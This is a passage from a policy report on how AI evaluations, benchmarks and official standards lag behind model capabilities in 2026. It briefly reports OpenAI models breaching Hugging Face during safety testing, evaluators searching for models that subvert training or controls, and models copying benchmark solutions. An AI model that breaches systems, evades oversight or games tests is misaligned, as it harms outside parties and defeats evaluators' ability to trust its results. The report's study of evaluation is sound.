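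Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration in a June 30 letter to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers.

The centre seems to have made exceptions to the halt without returning to regular reports. The joint report on Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, and the institutes updated it on August 12. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre, but this was a new test rather than a government report on a particular model. On November 8, the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

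### The UK institute measured a trend, and models exceeded it

The UK institute had more money and staff, so it could write its own cyber tests instead of waiting for public ones. It first estimated from its timed hacking tasks that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that faster trend.

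The revision matters to anyone planning a test because it greatly shortens the time the test will stay hard. In the earlier example, a test takes six months to build, and its longest tasks are eight times as long as the best model can manage at the start. Once finished, the test stays hard for 18 months if the doubling time is eight months, but only about eight months if it is 4.7 months.

Leading models are also nearing the top score on the institute's simulated attacks. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released models with private weights have since finished it, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10. The most capable US models now reach step 28.5 on average, which leaves little room to measure better models.

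The institute's own tests are becoming outdated quickly, like the public ones. But it had timed tasks and results from a series of models, so it could see how far off its first forecast was. An evaluator with only Cybench scores would have seen the best models reach 100% but couldn't have told how fast they were still improving.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the first such partnership. Faculty's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and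 talk to staff. In principle, they could learn about a new capability almost as soon as the developer does.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a further reason for evaluators to work inside AI developers. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development. Its main example is from July, when OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

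Anthropic's choice of Accenture raised doubts about independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the day of the announcement, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would fund its own work, but critics question METR's independence too because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

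OpenAI began its programme on November 16 with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls. The other assignments appear in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether models do what they should) and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
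- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it discovers.

Depending on the assignment, evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak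 to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since few employees work under such restrictions.

The subject of the work may matter more for the evaluation lag than these restrictions do. All four assignments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. None involves testing models' hacking or biology skills, so the programme does not yet help an evaluator in SecureBio's position. Accenture's work at Anthropic does include red-teaming the models.

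Access alone may also fail to produce usable evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, the 16 people who answered had an employee's access to Claude Opus 4.6 and still disagreed about whether it could replace a junior researcher. Outside evaluators who joined the survey would only have added more opinions. To produce evidence, they would need a test whose result could prove them wrong. Even test results are hard to apply outside the settings in which the testers got them, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR.

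Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Apollo Research got OpenAI to agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should be able to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none or lacked the access to look.

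## How benchmarks are corrected, replaced and retired

Outside evaluators who reuse an existing benchmark depend on somebody maintaining it. Someone has to notice that the benchmark has a fault, or that the best models have reached its top score, and then audit the questions. Its owner may then publish a corrected version, or people who recommended it may withdraw their support, and users may switch to another benchmark. Usually nobody is obliged to take any of these steps. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person describes auditing a whole coding benchmark and finding that models could not solve 15–24% of its tasks. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's public repository and got no reply.

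Faults like these matter for safety decisions because a wrong answer key, or a test that rejects correct work, makes a capable model look weaker than it is and so gives false reassurance. OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and it has audited two of the main coding benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified had both faults and leaks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests the model never sees. Those tests come from the fix that human programmers wrote at the time, so some of them require details that the report does not mention. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems, and it published 500 of the problems that passed this check under the name SWE-bench Verified.

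Progress on SWE-bench Verified later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. To pass one problem, a model had to create a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentions that name.

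The error rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a model. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the 500. If none of the 82 can be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most about 84%, and the best model had already reached 81%.

Some models already knew details of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Because this knowledge raised scores while the benchmark's faults lowered them, nobody could tell the net effect from a score. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench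 Pro to other developers.

### OpenAI's recommended replacement lasted about five months

Scale AI had built SWE-bench Pro as a harder test, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark and described the move in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

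An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run each project's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

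If 30% of the tasks are broken and 70% are sound, the best model, which passed 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are easy to explain, because OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Others may have come from cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

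### Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath shortly before models exhausted it

The research group Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI. The 50 hardest problems form Tier 4, which dates from July 2025. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

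On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

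The repaired Tier 4 stayed useful for three months. On September 12, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. Tier 4 had lasted a little over 14 months, and more than a third of its problems were faulty for the first 11.

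Faults may come to light this late because, while models fail most of the problems, a problem with a wrong answer key looks like another hard one. The error stands out when models solve nearly everything else, or when several of them agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mild case from January 2026, when Epoch AI noticed an error in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

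AI tools now make audits cheaper. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents marked fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did. The agents therefore seem to have been biased toward accepting tasks as valid, although a model might be expected to label any question it cannot solve as faulty.

Epoch AI could repair FrontierMath because it owned the problems and most faults affected only individual problems. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and could likewise have deleted the 82 flawed problems, but the leaks would have remained because every problem came from public code that developers use to train models.

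### A harder test costs more than the one it replaces

METR needs to time people completing its time-horizon tasks, which is expensive. One METR researcher estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is a little over $300 an hour, and does not include designing the tasks.

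A hundred specialists could do all the timing in a week, but first somebody has to write and check 50 week-long tasks and find 100 available people with the right skills. If the best model already had a 16-hour horizon, models might catch up with the 32-hour tasks before anyone had finished building them. A leading developer can also afford a million dollars much more easily than a university group can, so the organizations best able to pay for new tests are often those whose models will be tested.

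Grading can take a lot of work too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems ten problems that they had solved but never published. In the project's second round, according to the paper, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions by hand, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

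Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a new reasoning benchmark can no longer have all four features that used to go together. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists these as text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch AI announced on September 1, lacks the last of these. It consists of 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There is no answer key to get wrong or leak, and no human solving time to measure. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%.

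This approach has its own drawbacks. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Once a model's solution is published, later models can learn it. Failure on these problems also does little to rule out dangerous capabilities, since a model could be dangerous long before it can solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

### A proposal for retiring benchmarks

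In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal procedure for deprecating benchmarks, by which they mean no longer using them to evaluate current and future models. They give seven reasons for deprecating a benchmark.

| Reason | Example or explanation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top models are near the maximum score | None specified |
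| Contamination | Models have memorised the questions | Often partial: remove leaked items |
| Statistical bias | A model scores well by always giving the commonest answer | Often partial: rebalance the items |
| Many errors in the answers | One review found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed in MMLU | Depends on how many items are wrong |
| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words, as a test of a reasoning model | Usually full |
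| Outdated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real users need several | Usually full |
| Changed meanings | Labels no longer mean what they did when people wrote them | None specified |

Partial deprecation keeps the valid parts of a benchmark and corrects or removes the rest. The revised benchmark gets a new version number, and a published report explains how to read the old scores. Epoch AI's June correction of FrontierMath is close to a partial deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law that builds up over time.

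Under the proposal, the people who made a benchmark would normally decide whether to deprecate it, because they know it best. If they have moved on or refuse to act, a government agency, an industry panel or a public-interest group could deprecate the benchmark instead and add it to a public list. The benchmark's makers could appeal, and a board of independent experts would review decisions. The proposal has no force unless a public body or an industry group adopts it. A regulator that adopted it could require developers to stop relying on the listed tests.

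The two SWE-bench audits show that an official list naming a replacement would have sent everyone to another test with serious faults. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a partly fictional notice that gives users of the original SWE-bench from May to November 2025 to move to SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that deadline, OpenAI stopped endorsing Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later stopped endorsing too. Six months' notice is also twice as long as the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath lasted. For tests of dangerous abilities, a list would probably need to take effect within weeks, with each replacement audited as carefully as the test it replaces.

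### Could developers retire the tests that embarrass them?

San Joaquin and colleagues worry mostly that developers have little reason to give up benchmarks on which their models look good. But OpenAI, itself a developer, twice withdrew support from a coding benchmark. It had a possible motive to discredit software engineering tests, because Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's models did better in that field than their general ability would predict.

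This suspicion is hard to sustain for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI explained its method, retracting its own advice was awkward, and the independent audit on LessWrong also found many unsolvable tasks. A developer could be right about every question it rejects but still treat its rivals unfairly by auditing only the benchmarks on which they lead. An independent review board would help most with choosing which benchmarks to audit.

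High benchmark scores are usually good publicity, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as a bioweapons test, may force a developer to add costly safeguards. A developer whose model scores high on such a test therefore has a reason to call it saturated and drop it. The test may well be saturated, but the score is still some evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, and that evidence should not be discarded with the test. The deprecation report could state that the last result stands until a better test gives a reason to set it aside.

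### Correcting a test breaks the comparison with older models

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 38% on the old version of Tier 4, or 18 of the 48 private problems. Suppose that all 18 were sound, and that the model could not get credit on any of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed. Then it had solved 18 of roughly 30 sound problems, or about 60%. On that assumption, more than a third of the apparent rise from 38% to GPT-6 Astra's 98% would come from the correction and would reflect no improvement in the models. (Some of the faults may have had no effect on scores, in which case the share is smaller.)

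Keeping the faulty version would keep new scores comparable with old ones, but the scores would be wrong. The alternative is to recalculate the old scores, and the work this takes depends on the fault. Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the answers models had already given. The other had a faulty statement, so models had to try it again, and Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. Changes to settings can also make old and new scores incomparable. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text models could process, because more of them were reaching the limit, and it reran only a selection of recent strong models.

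Correcting a score is much easier if evaluators keep each model's answer to every question. They can then drop the bad questions and recalculate the score from the rest, without rerunning models that may no longer be available. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million such answers from 444 models. Publishing the questions with the answers would make leaks more likely, but the owner of a private benchmark could withhold the records and publish only the revised scores.

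## How the United States revises its official tests and thresholds

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark about a month after warning of errors in it, because it owned the problems and needed nobody else's agreement. By contrast, NIST publishes drafts of its testing guidance and asks for comments, which takes months. For hacking, a June 2026 executive order gave the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence agency, the main say over a classified threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether that threshold changes.

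### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments for 60 days. The draft contains advice on choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote this voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that build, use or evaluate AI.

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported that NIST thinks benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the assessment is subjective, conditions keep changing, or people take part. Tests of dangerous abilities often have one of these last three problems. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but hacking benchmarks have gone out of date within months, and biological uplift depends on what a person does with the model's answers.

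NIST also advises evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures the ability of interest or only a proxy, to report the uncertainty in a score, and not to generalise beyond what the benchmark covers. An evaluator who followed this advice in April 2026 would have described Claude Mythos Preview's 100% on Cybench as success at hacking puzzles, which are a proxy for attacks on real software. That description would have prevented a mistaken conclusion but would not have revealed that the model could write Firefox exploits.

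One public comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged NIST to make reliability a separate goal of testing because accuracy alone is not enough. Two models can have the same average score even if one solves the same tasks every time and the other succeeds unpredictably. The difference matters less to an attacker who can retry an exploit than to a novice in a laboratory who can't tell which answers are wrong. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily see what other objections it received.

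As of December 2026, more than eight months after the comment period ended, NIST does not seem to have published a final version. Other bodies have used the draft anyway. In July, NAAIMES referred its readers to it for advice on testing AI agents. The delay probably does less harm than delaying a benchmark would, since advice about reporting uncertainty remains sound when a new model appears. But the field changed a good deal even during the 60-day comment period, when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week after the period ended.

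In August NIST released another draft, NIST AI 200-2. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, describes the draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. A company that used this method could replace an outdated test on its own, though its results would be hard to compare with another company's. In October, after that summer's testing incidents, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

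### An attempt to speed up formal standards

None of this guidance is a formal standard. In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project, AI Standards Zero Drafts, to speed up the writing of formal standards and let more people take part. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a nearly complete draft. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation, whose members can use it as a starting point.

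NIST chose two topics, AI testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets. The documentation draft came first, in July 2026, with comments open until September 16, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The project took about 16 months to produce this first draft, and a standards organisation still has to consider the text after NIST revises it.

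The work on testing is further behind. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules around the world, lists an outline that was open for comment from July 15 to September 12, 2025, but lists no later step. The eventual draft will be a general framework, and NIST has said it "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Even if the project succeeds, someone else will have to write the test for any particular ability. Leaving methods out may be sensible, because a standard that named a benchmark could be obsolete before a committee approved it.

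### A classified test for hacking

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary scheme for examining the strongest ones before release. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

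| Task | Who is responsible under the order |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with White House officials and NIST |
| Set the threshold | The director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and defence officials |
| Decide whether a particular model reaches it | "The Federal Government", at a developer's request |
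| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | The developer and the government together |

The order's wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination" is for the director to make. The phrase most naturally refers to the threshold itself, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model has crossed the threshold. On either reading, the NSA has the main say. The order does not name NIST, which writes the government's public guidance on benchmarks, among the bodies to be consulted about the threshold.

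A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come some time after that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 recommends for an independent evaluation and far more than the four that SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement, so a developer can decline to take part.

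The agencies must "develop and maintain" the benchmark, but the order sets no date for reviewing it and doesn't require them to announce revisions. The threshold could quickly become outdated. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the UK AI Security Institute's figure, models in August 2027 would complete tasks roughly six times as long as when the agencies finished their work.

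If ordinary models become good enough to cross a fixed threshold, the NSA's testers will have more and more models to review and less time for the most dangerous ones. A model that gains a skill the benchmark doesn't test can also stay below the threshold and so not be reviewed.

### What is known about its use

In early August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. Only participating companies would get the details, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

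Reports differ on how much the companies had seen by then. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. Both accounts could be right if the draft was an earlier version. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so the order may have changed who controls the testing more than the tests themselves.

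The government seems to be using the scheme. On August 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing, though its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by a US non-profit, claimed that new frontier models were already going through the review. This is one side's allegation, but it fits the NSA official's account.

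The lawsuit has revealed little else. Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and a list of participants under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued four agencies on September 1 to enforce the request (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus found almost everything of substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot find out whether the NSA has revised its benchmark since August.

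### Should the test be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the benchmark includes unpatched software flaws, publishing it would also give attackers a list of targets. Secret tasks are also less likely to leak into training data.

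A testing scheme can keep its test data secret and still make its rules public. In July 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme with open rules and participation terms that tests models on data their developers never see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that any organisation that accepts the rules can submit a model or contribute a test, so the collection can keep growing. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the programme doesn't measure hacking. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

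Secrecy also does not prevent a test from becoming too easy or containing mistakes. FrontierMath's hardest tier was almost entirely private and still had serious faults for 11 months. If the NSA's benchmark had similar faults, only people with access to it could notice them, and most of those people would work for the agencies that built it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that, as it interprets the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts who could catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final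 decision.

This would probably catch some technical errors, and the centres would not use up any of the 30 days if they reviewed the benchmark between models. But they already work for the agencies that build the benchmark, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal only partly addresses Hickok's complaint, which is about public accountability. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the agencies have for building the benchmark. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA was revising the test every month or nobody had the money to update it.

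Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that doesn't know the terms can't easily judge whether to take part.

### A joint test of chemistry knowledge

DualChem is a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and NIST's testing centre. Scale AI withholds the questions so that models cannot train on them, but it has described the test and the results to FedScoop. The government chose chemistry after Scale AI asked which national security subject to begin with.

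DualChem's 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a question might concern how to synthesise a protein, a process that can make something useful or dangerous.

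Scale AI tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, so the test was not close to saturation when it was released. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four points either way from random error alone. Under NIST's draft guidance, evaluators would report this margin.

DualChem also tests whether safeguards respond to danger. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. Even when they recognised that an answer might be misused, they usually gave it. Scale AI's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

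Scale AI and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later, in October 2026. Building the test may have taken less time, since work may have started well after the announcement. Developers had to make decisions without it in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 protections against help with weapons of mass destruction in May 2025, three months after the partnership began. Scale AI hopes the arrangement will be a model for other subjects, and a second test might be quicker because the two organisations have now worked together. Scale AI leaves it to the government to analyse the results and decide how to respond, and there is no published threshold for DualChem scores.

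### Company standards and California's yearly review

Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, and the Trump administration has largely left the details on other dangers to the companies. In December 2026, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House had agreed on deadlines for carrying it out. They are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and publish a timetable for internal controls in areas including cybersecurity and biology. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum standards for those controls. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, so the audited companies will also write the standards.

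California has put regular reviews into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to amend the law to make any change.

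Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The publication requirement makes it harder for a company to change a capability threshold quietly, but it doesn't require the new threshold to be better than the old one.

California's definition depends on computing power and revenue, so it does not have to keep up with each new skill, even though a yearly review is slow compared with the pace of hacking tests. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it, dangerous models could fall below the line, and the yearly review gives the state a regular chance to notice. The department must also take account of similar thresholds in federal law and guidance. The NSA's threshold would be an obvious one to consider, but California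 can't write a classified number into a public law.

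## How European rules and international standards are updated

NIST's Zero Drafts project speeds up only the first part of developing a formal standard. Once a standards organisation takes over the text, its members still have to comment and vote on it, and at ISO the whole process can take three years. The European Union relies on formal standards for part of its AI Act, but for the most capable general-purpose models it uses a code of practice, which requires "state-of-the-art" tests without naming any.

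### The life of an ISO standard

An ISO standard starts as a proposal to a technical committee. The proposer has to define the standard's scope and explain why people need it, according to *ISO Standards lifecycle*, a guide by the consultancy Critical Catalyst. An idea that is not ready can wait as a preliminary item with no target dates. The stages and voting times below come from *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Standard Norge, Norway's national standards body.

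| Stage | What happens | Time for voting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether to start the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if they choose |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | None |
| Committee | The committee seeks consensus on the draft (optional) | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final draft (normally skipped) | 8 weeks |
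| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | None |

ISO's default path takes up to 36 months. The shortest path goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry and can take as little as nine months. ISO counts these times from when members approve the proposal, so they leave out any earlier work. Voting and translation take only 28 weeks of the default path. Most of the three years is spent writing the text and settling disagreements about it, so shorter votes would not save much time.

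According to an older ISO planning guide, a standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 members vote, at least 20 must vote yes, and eight no votes block the standard even if the other 22 are in favor. A large country or company therefore can't push a text through on its own, and supporters have to persuade most of their opponents.

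A consensus standard is slow to develop, but it gives people who don't trust each other a method they have all had a chance to criticise. A buyer in one country can accept a test from another, and a developer can't quietly change the rule after a bad result. However, the method has to stay useful long enough to justify the work. Tier 4 of FrontierMath stayed useful for a little over 14 months, less than half of ISO's default time for developing a standard.

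Standards bodies usually review a published standard at least once every five years, though the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, adds a caveat for fast-changing technologies such as AI. A committee can start a revision sooner, but must then agree on a new text.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A harmonised standard gives them a recognised way to comply. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard gains its legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a "presumption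 of conformity". Providers may use another method, but they must prove that it is good enough.

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN-CENELEC, whose AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21, prepares a text with experts from national delegations. An annex matches each requirement in the text to a provision of the law, and independent consultants check the match. National bodies comment and vote. The Commission then does its own review of the finished standard before citing it, as its *General FAQ* explains.

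The Commission asked CEN-CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, cybersecurity and quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN-CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

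By October 2026, only one of the standards had legal force. That standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities a provider should have. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and it took legal effect on October 14, when the Commission cited it. That was 41 months after the original request. Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

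The other standards are further behind. The table uses catalogue entries for three CEN-CENELEC drafts (*prEN 18286*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*) and the cover page of a fourth, *AI Risk Management* (2026).

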